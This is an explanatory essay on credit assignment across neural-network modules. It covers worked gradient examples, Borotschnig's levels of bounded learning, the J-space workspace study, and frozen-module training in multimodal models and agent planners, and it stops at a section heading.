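# Credit Assignment Across Modules: From Frozen Weights to End-to-End Training

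## What is a module, and what does it mean to assign credit to one?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a learning system contributed to a result, and so how each part should change. It arises whenever a single score measures the combined work of many parts. Every method of training a neural network handles this problem somehow, usually without the engineer having to think about it. Once a system consists of several modules, how to handle it becomes a design decision. A designer can keep every module fixed, train one of them, use one module's errors to update another, or train them all on a single objective.

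### A retriever and a language model

Many question-answering systems have two parts. A retriever searches a collection of documents and picks out a few passages, and a language model then uses those passages to answer the question. Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the system answers 1859, the year digging began, instead of 1869. The retriever may have fetched only a passage about the digging, or it may have fetched the right passage and the language model took the wrong date from it. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases, but the first calls for fixing the retriever and the second for fixing the language model.

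Both parts are neural networks, and what a neural network does depends on its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. A common loss for a language model is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises slightly and the others stay put. An optimiser turns the gradient into changes. The simplest one, gradient descent, multiplies each entry by a small constant η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter:

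new θ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

The retriever and the language model are modules, which are parts of a system with their own parameters and a defined input and output. The interface is what one module passes to another. Here it is a few text passages, but in other systems it can be a label or a string of numbers.

The literature often uses the word "module" more loosely. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its subsystems are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other, and writes a modular model as a function f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where each module mᵢ has its own parameters μᵢ. By this definition, even the stacked layers of an ordinary deep network give it a modular structure. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, likewise treat a network as a chain of functions with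 separate parameters, where a function can be as small as one component of a layer.

The loose sense of "module" is too broad for assigning blame. A developer can say what a good retriever returns (passages that contain the answer) without mentioning the language model, and can then swap in any other retriever that does the same. Salatiello lists such substitution among the basic operations that modular design permits in engineering. A layer in the middle of a network also has an input and an output, but usually nobody has specified what its output should be, so there is no independent standard for judging it faulty.

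A frozen module is one whose parameters the optimiser does not update. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Flamingo, a model that handles images and text together. Its developers froze an existing vision model and an existing language model, and trained only new layers to connect them. A global loss is an objective computed from the output of the whole system, such as the probability of "1869". A local loss is computed from one module's output and trains only that module. For example, a retriever's local loss could be a penalty applied whenever none of the retrieved passages contains the answer.

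### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky gave the classic statement of the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He considered a program that plays chess or checkers. Success is clearly defined, since the game ends in a win or a loss, but it depends on a vast number of internal decisions. If the program wins, Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

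One could divide credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this would work only when the elements are sufficiently independent, and he added that machines built that way are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

Minsky's example of failure was Friedberg's program-writing machine. It generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and ran each on a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits. After a success, it made that program's instructions more likely to appear again in the same positions. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that a single instruction is the wrong thing to credit, because whether it helps depends on the instructions around it. In his view, credit for a working program can go only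 to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

A subroutine is similar to a module, so the choice of parts matters even before credit is divided among them. Minsky's remedy, following Allen Newell, was to break the task into subgoals and reward each one, so that "success" has some local meaning. This is the idea behind a local loss, and it requires someone to know what the subgoals are.

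### Which part, and which moment

Minsky's word "decisions" covers two problems that later writers separated. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines structural credit assignment as dividing the credit for an action's outcome among the components, or internal decisions, that could have contributed to that action. Temporal credit assignment divides the credit for the outcomes of a sequence of actions among those actions.

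Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, use games to illustrate structural and temporal credit assignment. In robot soccer, a learning algorithm faces the structural problem when it has to judge one player's role in the team's win. The temporal problem arises after a win at checkers, when the player has to work out which moves mattered most and which did harm. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment* (2023) cites Minsky for the temporal problem, but his text also contains the structural one, since a chess program makes many internal decisions during a single move. Neuroscience sometimes adds a third form, contextual credit assignment, which *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) considers as the task of crediting a cue or an action in the right context.

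The line between part and moment is less firm than the games suggest. Agogino and Tumer take a single agent that moves through a series of states and assign a separate small learner to each state, which turns a question about moves into one about members of a team. *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposite conversion, treating each layer of a network as one time step and the passage from input to prediction as a short episode with a single reward at the end. Backpropagation through time, a standard way of training networks that carry information from one step to the next, uses a conversion similar to Agogino and Tumer's. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), unrolling time reduces the temporal problem to the spatial one, which is assigning credit across the depth of the network.

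The Suez example has one question, one answer and one loss, so it poses no temporal credit assignment problem. *Reinforcement Learning*, a page from the University of Wisconsin's computer science department, states more generally that feedback after every action removes the temporal problem. The structural problem remains, and it is the focus from here on.

The credit assignment problem delayed progress in neural networks for years. Early learning rules changed a unit's connections in proportion to the unit's error, which works for output units because their output can be compared with the right answer. LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* explains that these rules couldn't be applied to hidden units, which are in the interior of the network, because they have no directly observable outcome and so nobody could define their error.

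Backpropagation uses the chain rule to work backwards from the loss, computing how the loss would respond to a small change in each unit's output. It uses that rate in place of the missing error. Gupta and colleagues call backpropagation the most widely used solution to structural credit assignment. They note that it requires differentiable activations and losses, and a full forward and then backward pass before any hidden unit can update. A module in the middle of a larger system is in the same position as a hidden unit, except that somebody may have written a specification for the module.

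### Two modules and one error

An example with two modules, each with one parameter, shows how the chain rule assigns blame. Module A takes a number x and computes z = a·x, and module B computes y = b·z. By specification, A should halve x and B should pass z on unchanged, so the correct values are a = 0.5 and b = 1. The actual values are a = 0.5 and b = 3, so A is correct and B is faulty because it triples z instead of copying it.

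Let x = 2, let the target for y be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(y − 1)². Going forwards:

- z = 0.5 · 2 = 1
- y = 3 · 1 = 3
- error = 3 − 1 = 2
- L = ½ · 2² = 2

Going backwards, the rate at which L changes with y is just the error, 2. To reach b, the chain rule multiplies this by the rate at which y changes with b, which is z. To reach a, it has to go through B, so it multiplies by b and then by x:

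- ∂L/∂b = error · z = 2 · 1 = 2
- ∂L/∂a = error · b · x = 2 · 3 · 2 = 12

A was right, yet its correction is six times as large as B's. A factor of two is harmless and comes from A's input, which is twice as large as B's. The remaining factor of three is b itself, because any change in a reaches the output through B, which triples it. In general, the ratio of A's gradient entry to B's is b/a, so A's share of the correction grows as b rises further above its correct value. With b = 10, the ratio would be 20.

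The gradient is correct, but it measures leverage, meaning how much the loss would change if a parameter moved a little, and a has more leverage than b. Fault is a different quantity, which we can measure by correcting a module and seeing how much the loss falls. This adapts a method from Agogino and Tumer, who score each member of a team by the difference between the team's result and the result with that member's contribution removed. Correcting B to b = 1 makes the output 1 and reduces the loss from 2 to 0. Correcting A changes nothing because A already meets its specification, so by this measure B has all of the blame.

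But the measurement needs a specification for each module. The gradient needs only the loss, which here contains no term for z, so setting a = 1/6 would bring y to its target just as well as setting b = 1.

### Blocking the gradient

A stop-gradient, written sg, passes a value forward unchanged, so sg(z) = z, but blocks the gradient in the backward pass, where its derivative is treated as zero. (In the machine-learning library PyTorch, it is called "detach".) Placing it between A and B makes the output y = b · sg(a·x). In the forward pass, z is still 1, y is still 3 and the loss is still 2. The gradient for b is also still 2, but the gradient for a falls from 12 to 0.

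Freezing B has quite a different effect. The optimiser then leaves b alone, but the gradient still travels through B on its way to A, and A still receives 12. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives:

| Arrangement | Gradient reaching a | a after the step | b after the step | z after the step | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules learn from the global loss | 12 | 0.38 | 2.98 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
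| B frozen | 12 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Stop-gradient between A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 2.98 | 1 | 1.96 |

Joint training cuts the loss by more than half in a single step, but nearly all of that gain comes from changing A, which was already correct. After the step, z is 0.76, so A no longer meets its specification. With the stop-gradient, the loss barely changes, but z is still half of x and the small correction goes to the faulty module.

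Freezing A instead would give the same numbers as the stop-gradient, but only because A comes first in the chain. If a third module fed A, the gradient would still pass through a frozen A to that module, whereas a stop-gradient after A would block it from reaching either one. With a stop-gradient, A can also still learn from a loss of its own. With the local loss ½(z − x/2)², for example, A is already correct at z = 1 and x = 2, so the loss and its gradient are both zero and A does not change.

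A stop-gradient determines in advance which modules a given loss can change, whether or not they caused the error. Suppose instead that A is at fault, with a = 1 and b = 1. A now outputs 2 when it should output 1, and B is correct, so the final output is 2. With the stop-gradient in place and no local loss for A, only b is updated. Its gradient is 1 · 2 = 2, which pushes b below its correct value to compensate for A's error.

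The retriever and the language model have a barrier of this kind between them even if nobody adds one. The retriever chooses five passages and drops the rest, and this discrete choice has no derivative, so gradients cannot pass back through it. According to Salatiello, the same obstacle prevents end-to-end gradient descent in networks that switch whole modules on or off, so developers use reinforcement learning, evolutionary algorithms or a randomised version of the choice. Without a method like these, a loss on the answer "1859" changes only the language model, even when the retriever fetched the wrong passage.

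## What are the levels between frozen weights and end-to-end optimisation?

A stop-gradient between two modules determines which of them a given loss can change. A system with more modules and losses needs many such decisions. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) sorts the possible arrangements into five levels, from the lowest, where no weights change while the system is in use, to the highest, where one objective trains every module.

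The scale appears in only a few lines of a paper on another subject. Borotschnig asks whether an artificial agent can have emotion-like control, meaning internal signals similar to fear or loneliness that steer its behaviour, without the design features that major theories associate with consciousness. His answer relies on constraints that an engineer can check, one of which limits how the agent may learn.

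### An agent in a crowd

Borotschnig's example agent moves through a crowd on a flat surface. Perception turns its raw observations, such as the distances and directions of its neighbours, into a category like "moderately crowded". A controller, S, then draws on two sources. The first is the agent's current needs for company and independence. The further a need is from its target, the stronger the resulting affect, which is represented by a handful of numbers for pleasantness, intensity, arousal and drive. The second is memory, which looks up past episodes in similar categories and gives S only a summary of how they felt and which kinds of behaviour worked. S combines the two sources, weighs broad policies such as SEEK, AVOID and REST, and converts the result into a movement. Afterwards, S evaluates the outcome, and memory stores the new episode.

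Borotschnig places four constraints on this design:

- **R1, no global broadcast.** No internal channel may carry open-ended content to several different subsystems that can each put it to their own use.
- **R2, no metarepresentation.** The system has no representations about its having internal states.
- **R3, no autobiographical consolidation.** Nothing joins separate episodes into a running account of the agent's history.
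- **R4, bounded learning.** Credit assignment stays inside module boundaries, with no optimisation across modules that would couple the whole system.

The five levels describe how far a system can move from R4. Borotschnig describes each in one line, but his controller provides examples.

At L0, the deployed system is frozen and may never have been trained. His own worked example is at this level because he sets its parameters by hand. At L1, an optimiser tunes parameters only within S. It might adjust the numbers that turn a need for company into a preference for SEEK. At L2, several of S's internal maps adapt, such as the map from affect to policies and the weights that blend needs with memory. At L3, credit passes between S and perception or memory, so a bad outcome for S could change how perception sorts crowds into categories. L4 is end-to-end optimisation through all pathways.

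Going from L1 to L2 only increases how much of S can change. At L2, a gradient can already run back through several of S's maps in a row, which makes S a small end-to-end system. Going from L2 to L3 is a bigger change because it lets one module's error change another module, which R4 forbids. Borotschnig therefore advises cautious developers to keep deployed systems at L0 to L2, and describes L3 and L4 as a graded departure from the safe region.

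### The isolation clause

To show that his agent can meet all four constraints, Borotschnig adds a Safe Interface Contract, a set of five rules about what S and memory may read, write and learn from. The fourth rule, SIC-4 ("gradient/optimizer isolation"), requires frozen weights in deployment and sets three conditions for any training beforehand. No loss outside S may depend on stored episodes or on anything derived from them. Each module must have its own optimiser. Developers must not train modules on logs that contain data from earlier episodes.

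SIC-4 is stricter than R4. If S keeps tuning itself after deployment, the system is at L1 or L2 and satisfies R4, but it violates the contract, which allows no learning in use. The two are compatible because Borotschnig needs the contract only as a sufficient condition. He has to show that at least one agent satisfies R1 to R4, so he can make that agent as restricted as he likes.

If modules A and B from the earlier example each had their own optimiser but still received gradients from the global loss, a step of plain gradient descent would change them exactly as it would with a single optimiser. SIC-4's detailed conditions don't explicitly forbid S's loss from reaching perception, so that prohibition has to come from the rule's title and from R4.

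The condition about logs covers cases where one module influences another without any gradient passing between them. If developers record which situations ended badly for the agent and later retrain perception on those records, S's results have changed perception, even though the two modules never shared an optimiser or a backward pass.

### Losses in rows, modules in columns

The scale applies to any modular system if we treat it as a grid, with a row for each loss and a column for each module. A mark in a cell means that the loss may update the module. For perception, controller and memory there are three losses computed from one module's output each, plus a global loss:

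| Loss computed from | Updates perception | Updates controller | Updates memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception's output | local | cross-module | cross-module |
| The controller's output | cross-module | local | cross-module |
| Memory's output | cross-module | cross-module | local |
| The whole system's output | cross-module | cross-module | cross-module |

R4 permits only the three local cells on the diagonal. Memory's column refers to its parameters, such as the weights that rank past episodes by similarity, and leaves out the episodes it stores. The five levels fill in the grid like this:

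| Level | Loss in use | Perception | Controller | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | any | no | no | no |
| L1 | controller's | no | one part | no |
| L2 | controller's | no | several parts | no |
| L3 (one example) | controller's | yes | yes | no |
| L4 | global | yes | yes | yes |

L3 covers a wide range of systems because a single mark off the diagonal is enough to qualify. Borotschnig mentions only S at L1 and L2, so a system in which perception and memory also learn, each from its own loss, has no obvious place in his list. It fits best at L2 because it complies with R4.

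### Cases that are hard to place

*Gradients through a frozen module.* When B is frozen, A can still learn from the loss on B's output, as in the earlier example. A's update depends on an error measured at B's output, so the mark is off the diagonal and the system is at L3. This can look like local learning because only A changes.

*One reward for every module.* Suppose no gradient crosses any interface, and each module receives only one number, the score of the whole system. Module A can still learn by trial and error. If it tries a = 0.4 instead of 0.5, the final output falls from 3 to 2.4 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.98, so A keeps the change. A has then left its specification to compensate for B's fault, just as it did under joint training, and a check for gradients at the boundary would not detect this.

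Borotschnig does not discuss this case. It belongs at L3 at least, since the global loss determines every module's update. It falls short of L4 because no credit flows back along the pathways between modules, so each module has to estimate its own influence on the score. The grid does not show this difference, because its bottom row has the same three marks for a shared reward as for end-to-end gradients. A full description therefore also has to state how credit reaches each module.

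*Modules trained in turn.* A developer can train A with B frozen, then B with A frozen. If both stages use the global loss, the first step moves a to 0.38 and the second moves b from 3 to about 2.99. Only one module learns at a time, but by the end the global loss has changed both, much as in joint training. If each stage uses a local loss instead, the system stays at L2, since the order of training does not affect the level.

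Even so, bounded learning does not guarantee that modules are replaceable, because the second module may come to depend on the first. If S learns from the outputs of a finished perception module, it can adapt to that module's tendencies, such as classifying sparse crowds as dense. Replacing the perception module might then degrade S, even though no credit has crossed the boundary.

Developers can train a system's modules jointly (L4) and then freeze them for release (L0). Borotschnig warns that shared objectives or end-to-end gradients before deployment may leave "residual dependencies frozen into the weights", even if the deployed system passes every test of gradient isolation. SIC-4 covers the training period for this reason. Readers cannot tell from "L0" alone how the weights were trained, however, so it is clearer to give one level for training and another for use.

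*Memory writes.* Borotschnig's agent adds an episode to memory after every action. He does not count this as learning under R4, which in his terms concerns changes to network weights or other architectural parameters. Storing episodes is part of his definition of emotion-like control, so if it counted as learning, no agent that met the definition could be frozen.

Stored episodes can still change behaviour a great deal. Memory's output for a policy is a weighted sum over similar episodes, in which each episode contributes its earlier preference for the policy multiplied by a success score between −1 and 1. Suppose only one episode is relevant, its preference for SEEK was 0.8 and its success score was −0.5. Memory then returns −0.4, which pushes the agent away from the crowd. Borotschnig also allows an offline maintenance pass that revises success scores in the light of later outcomes. If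 the approach eventually led to company and the pass raises the score to 0.5, memory returns +0.4 and the agent leans towards the crowd, even though no parameter has changed.

The maintenance pass can also give a small bonus to the actions that preceded a rare, very successful event. This is temporal credit assignment by the definition in the previous section, and the success scores depend on how well the whole agent performed. If those scores counted as parameters, the agent would be at L3. Borotschnig's rule is workable because an auditor can tell a stored record from a weight, but it means an agent at L0 can keep changing its behaviour.

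### Moving the boundary

These placements all assume we know where one module ends and the next begins. Redrawing those boundaries can change a system's level without changing its parameters, gradients or behaviour. If we treat perception, controller and memory as one module, training all three end to end becomes learning within a module, and L4 becomes L2. If we treat each of S's internal maps as a separate module, L2 becomes L3.

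For R1, Borotschnig does not let an agent meet the ban on global broadcast by calling itself one monolithic module. He treats subsystems as functionally distinct components with separable code paths and explicit interfaces, ideally running as separate processes. He sets no such condition for R4, though R4 needs one just as much.

His own controller shows why. The diagram of S includes the retrieval of episodes "for simplicity", although he says this step conceptually happens inside memory. Using S's loss to tune the weights that rank episodes by similarity is therefore L1 if retrieval belongs to S, as in the diagram, but L3 if it belongs to memory. Perception is equally ambiguous, because the diagram makes sorting observations into categories the first step of S's loop, whereas the definition of L3 places perception outside S.

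So a system's level depends on how it is divided into modules. Developers should choose the division before assigning a level, because if they draw the boundaries afterwards they can obtain almost any level. They should also base the division on something other than the training method, such as whether each part has a specification that someone can test without the other parts.

### Why bounded learning might matter for consciousness

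Borotschnig's concern about learning comes mainly from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars originated. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read, so that the person can report it, reason with it and act on it. Borotschnig's constraints concern this kind of consciousness, which philosophers call access consciousness and distinguish from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like.

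R1 bans a workspace directly, and R4 exists because training might create one that nobody designed. Suppose perception supplies S with a category and memory with a key for looking up episodes. If perception trains only on labelled examples of crowds, its loss does not reward detail beyond what the labels require. If the losses of S and memory also train perception, they reward any extra detail that helps either module. Both modules may then come to rely on the same rich internal code. Borotschnig warns that shared layers of this kind could act as "covert hubs", making content available to different subsystems even though the design has no broadcast channel.

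Borotschnig has a separate scale for broadcast, which runs from narrow interfaces between separate processors (B1), through shared encoders (B2) and common internal codes with routers (B3), to an explicit global workspace (B4). The worry is that moving a system up the learning scale also moves it up the broadcast scale. He presents this as a possibility, in a paper he calls a conceptual exploration.

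The interface limits how much detail joint training could get perception to pass on. If perception can send only one of eight categories, it sends at most three bits per step, which is too little for a detailed scene no matter how the system is trained. Joint training could still change what the eight categories mean. An interface of a thousand unrestricted numbers can carry much more information. The narrow, fixed interfaces that R1 allows therefore provide much of the protection even before R4 applies.

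Borotschnig treats R1 to R3 as the core constraints for his existence argument and includes R4 for completeness, because pressure to improve capabilities often leads developers to add learning. He also states that meeting all four constraints does not prove that a system lacks consciousness, nor does breaking them prove that it is conscious. The constraints assume functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. They also leave out theories that are not mainly about access. He suggests a possible fifth constraint for one of these, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system's causes and effects are connected.

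He makes a similarly modest claim about risk, that one system is plausibly safer than another if it satisfies all the same constraints and at least one more. This does not rank a system with cross-module learning and no workspace against a frozen system with a workspace.

### A workspace that training produced

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) provides evidence on the step from learning to broadcast. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the values in a shared list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the words the model might produce at that point or later. They averaged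 this effect over a thousand prompts to remove influences specific to any one text. The method gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction, which is a pattern of activity that disposes the model to produce that word. They call the set of states that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

The researchers selected the J-space only for its link to speech, then tested whether it also behaved like a workspace. In one experiment, they replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space more broadly reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions, to near zero with the strongest suppression. It barely affected accuracy on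 multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification.

In the middle layers, the weights of the next processing block also amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content, the rate at which the model reported a concept the researchers had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The J-space is a small part of the model's activity, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in any layer.

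This arrangement is already present in a model trained only to predict text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, though Gurnee and colleagues don't know when it first appears. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) stress that neither the architecture nor the training objective explicitly called for it. They think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. They have a stake in the result because they developed the neuronal version of workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Anthropic invited their assessment, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

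This supports part of Borotschnig's worry, because end-to-end training can produce workspace-like sharing that no engineer specified. But it does not show that the sharing arises because credit crosses module boundaries. The language model is a single network whose layers have no separate specifications, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. If we count the whole network as one module, it was trained at L2, which is within the range Borotschnig recommends. A large enough module could apparently develop an internal workspace even if credit never crossed its boundary.

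The architecture also supplied more of the sharing than the word "emerged" suggests. Every layer reads from and writes to the same running list of numbers, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a shared memory. The designers built this channel, and training added a selective format within it that carries a small part of the content and that many components can use.

We lack a comparison with an equally capable system trained module by module, so we cannot separate the effect of a global loss from the effect of tasks that demand flexible reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache lean towards the tasks as the explanation. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing, which both brains and machines arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results. If they are right, and keeping credit local stops a workspace from emerging, the system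 would be less flexible unless its designers added one by hand.

The likeness to a brain is also incomplete. Workspace theory predicts "ignition", in which information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once or not at all. When Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names into one input, the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 the model settled on one country. That resembles ignition, but a language model lacks the recurrent loops that sustain a thought in the brain. The researchers take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the result does not show whether the model has subjective experience.

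### Can a frozen system have a workspace?

One could also object to using the learning scale for this purpose at all, because credit assignment concerns how a system's weights were set, while a workspace concerns how information moves when the system runs. An engineer could write a program with fixed parameters and a shared scratchpad that every module can read and reuse, and it would be at L0 for learning but B4 for broadcast.

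Claude is a less artificial example. Dehaene and Naccache point out that conversations do not change its long-term connections. They cite this, along with its lack of a body, as a reason to doubt that it has a lasting sense of self, but they still describe the J-space as an analogue of the human workspace. In the swapping and suppression experiments, too, the researchers altered the model's activity but not its trained weights. Freezing a system therefore does not remove a workspace that formed earlier.

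Borotschnig can accept most of this, because he bans broadcast separately under R1 and extends SIC-4 to training before deployment. His agent is a safe case of L0 because he set its parameters by hand and gave it narrow interfaces; frozen weights alone would not be enough. But the objection shows that R4 is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding a workspace. The program with the scratchpad satisfies R4 and still has a workspace, while a jointly trained system whose modules exchange only three bits at a time may have no broadcast between them.

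R4 is most useful when nobody can check R1 directly. An engineer can see a scratchpad in a design document, but a hub hidden in learned representations is much harder to find, and Borotschnig calls reliable methods for detecting such hubs an open problem. Keeping credit local blocks one way a hub could form between modules, without anyone having to find it afterwards. The method behind the J-space is an early tool for inspecting learned representations directly. Gurnee and colleagues caution that it captures only part of the model's workspace and mostly misses concepts that have no single-token name. As such tools improve, developers concerned about hidden broadcast will need to rely less on restricting how the system learns.

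## What can a system do while some or all of its modules stay frozen?

A system's behaviour can change even when all its weights are frozen, as Borotschnig's agent showed. A language model computes its output from its weights and its context, which is the text it receives before it answers. Developers can change that text without training the model, by rewriting the instructions, adding retrieved documents, or saving notes from one session and inserting them into the next.

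*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) calls such systems pipeline-based because hand-written logic around the model supplies the planning, tools and memory. Developers prompt the model to reason step by step, and a program runs its tool calls and returns the results. When a conversation exceeds the context window, a summary replaces the older parts, and a database stores past exchanges for later retrieval.

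Changes made in this way can outlast the edit that caused them. For *Layered Mutability* (2026), Tallam ran a small test on an agent built from GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description called for caution and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories from a series of interactions, and then restored the original. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as whether to approve a contract. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the original was restored, so 68% of the shift remained, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0).

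The stored interactions came from users who preferred speed and confidence, so the agent may have been following their recorded wishes rather than showing a lingering effect of the edited description. Tallam did not test an agent that had collected the same memories under the original description. In either case, the agent's behaviour changed while its weights stayed the same.

### What context cannot repair

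Tallam distinguishes changing an instruction from changing the interpreter of the instruction, as a weight update does. In the two-module example from earlier, suppose the faulty module B, which triples its input z, is frozen but can add a correction c from memory, so that y = 3z + c. When z = 1, a correction of −2 gives the right output, 1. When z = 2, the same correction gives 4 instead of 2. Memory can store a separate correction for each input, but it helps only with inputs that someone has already corrected. Changing B's weight from 3 to 1 gives the right output for every input.

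A large language model is more flexible than module B, since it can apply a general rule written in its prompt. But it can only use rules that its training prepared it to follow, and the system has to put them in its limited context again for each task. Notes also cannot restore information that a frozen module has discarded. If Borotschnig's perception module puts two different crowds in the same category, the controller cannot tell them apart, no matter how many episodes are stored in memory.

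### Connecting images to a frozen language model

One way to overcome these limits is to train a single module and keep the rest frozen. Early vision-language models did this because a trained language model was expensive to reproduce, and further training could make it worse at what it already did well.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built one such model, Frozen (*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, 2021). They trained an image encoder to turn a picture into a few vectors in the same format as the language model's word inputs. The frozen language model read these vectors and predicted a caption. The captioning error passed back through the language model to the encoder, the only part that changed. This puts Frozen at L3. They called the result a proof of concept. Frozen could learn a new image task from a few examples in its prompt, but performed far below systems trained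 on the full data for that task.

Flamingo (2022) froze both its image encoder and its language model and trained layers to connect them. Some of these layers sat between the language model's own layers, behind a gate that started at zero, so the language model behaved exactly as before when training began. BLIP-2 (2023) used a separate connector with 32 learned queries, which extract information from a frozen image encoder. It first trained the connector on pairs of images and texts without the large language model, then attached the frozen language model and passed the language model's error back to the connector.

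Many current multimodal models freeze modules only in preparatory stages, then train the encoder and the language model together. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes three stages. Moonshot first trained only the image encoder on about a trillion tokens (the small units of text or image that a model processes), using the captioning error of a 16-billion-parameter language model. In a very short second stage, it updated only the projector, the small network that connects the encoder to a trillion-parameter language model. It then trained the encoder and that larger model together on about 15 trillion tokens.

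In each training step, Moonshot's "Decoupled Encoder Process" ran the encoder separately from the language model to use the hardware more efficiently. It still passed the language model's gradient back to the encoder, so both parts learned from the same error.

### Training only the planner

Developers of language-model agents have moved less far towards joint training. Their systems often contain a planner, which breaks a task into steps, and other models or tools that carry out those steps. In 2025 several groups trained only the planner. Their reasons differed, but most concerned credit assignment.

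Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-Tool*, argued that making a single model learn tool selection, query writing and reasoning together makes training harder and noisier. Raw search results also clutter the model's reasoning. At WeChat, Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, pointed out that a reward based on the final answer can penalise correct searches when the error is in the summary. The gradients for planning and summarising also often oppose each other, and most business data has no verified answers to train on. Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, trained a small planner because commercial search systems already use a large frozen model to write answers, and training a planner for it is cheaper.

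Kimi K2.5 includes an orchestrator, a planner that creates subagents and gives them tasks to work on in parallel. According to Moonshot's announcement, it can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The developers froze the subagents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. *Kimi K2.5* explains that whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show which subagents did their jobs.

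| System | Part that learns | Frozen parts | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-Tool | 7-billion-parameter planner, which also writes the answer | GPT-4o mini, which runs web searches | Overlap between the answer and the correct one |
| RLTR, the WeChat system | Planner with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters | An untrained copy of the same base model, which writes the answer | Whether the tool calls gathered enough information |
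| AI-SearchPlanner | 7-billion-parameter planner | 32-billion-parameter model, which writes the answer | Correctness compared with simpler methods, quality of the search plan, and optionally cost |
| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | Orchestrator | Subagents made from fixed earlier versions of the model | Task success, plus temporary bonuses |

When only one module is trained, its reward can still depend on the others. RLTR comes closest to a local reward because a separate model scores the planner's tool calls without using the final answer, which puts RLTR within L2. AI-SearchPlanner and Kimi are at L3, since their rewards depend on the frozen modules' outputs. Agent-as-Tool is harder to place because the planner's output is also the final answer.

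AI-SearchPlanner's outcome reward is ½ + s − ½·s₀, where s is 1 if the system answers correctly and s₀ is 1 if the answering model would have succeeded without the planner, either unaided or with an ordinary search. Each is otherwise 0. A correct answer earns 1.5 if both simpler methods failed and 1 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if both failed and 0 otherwise. This is close to how Agogino and Tumer score a team member.

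Other systems train a search agent to find documents for a frozen main model. The 2025 survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* describes one called QAgent. In its second training stage, the agent's reward is 1 if the frozen model answers correctly from the documents the agent found, and 0 otherwise. In the Suez example, a search agent that found the right passage would get a reward of 0 if the frozen model misread the date. Freezing the main model determines which module is trained, but the reward can still penalize that module for the frozen model's mistakes.

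Kimi's orchestrator also needed help to discover parallel work. Its reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the result of the task. Early in training, an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. That reward alone would encourage it to create many subagents with no useful work, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The developers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only task success.

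The orchestrator also had a limit on its critical steps, which count its own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 31. Splitting the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 lowers the total to 16, while splitting the 10-step job leaves it at 31.

### How much the trained planner adds

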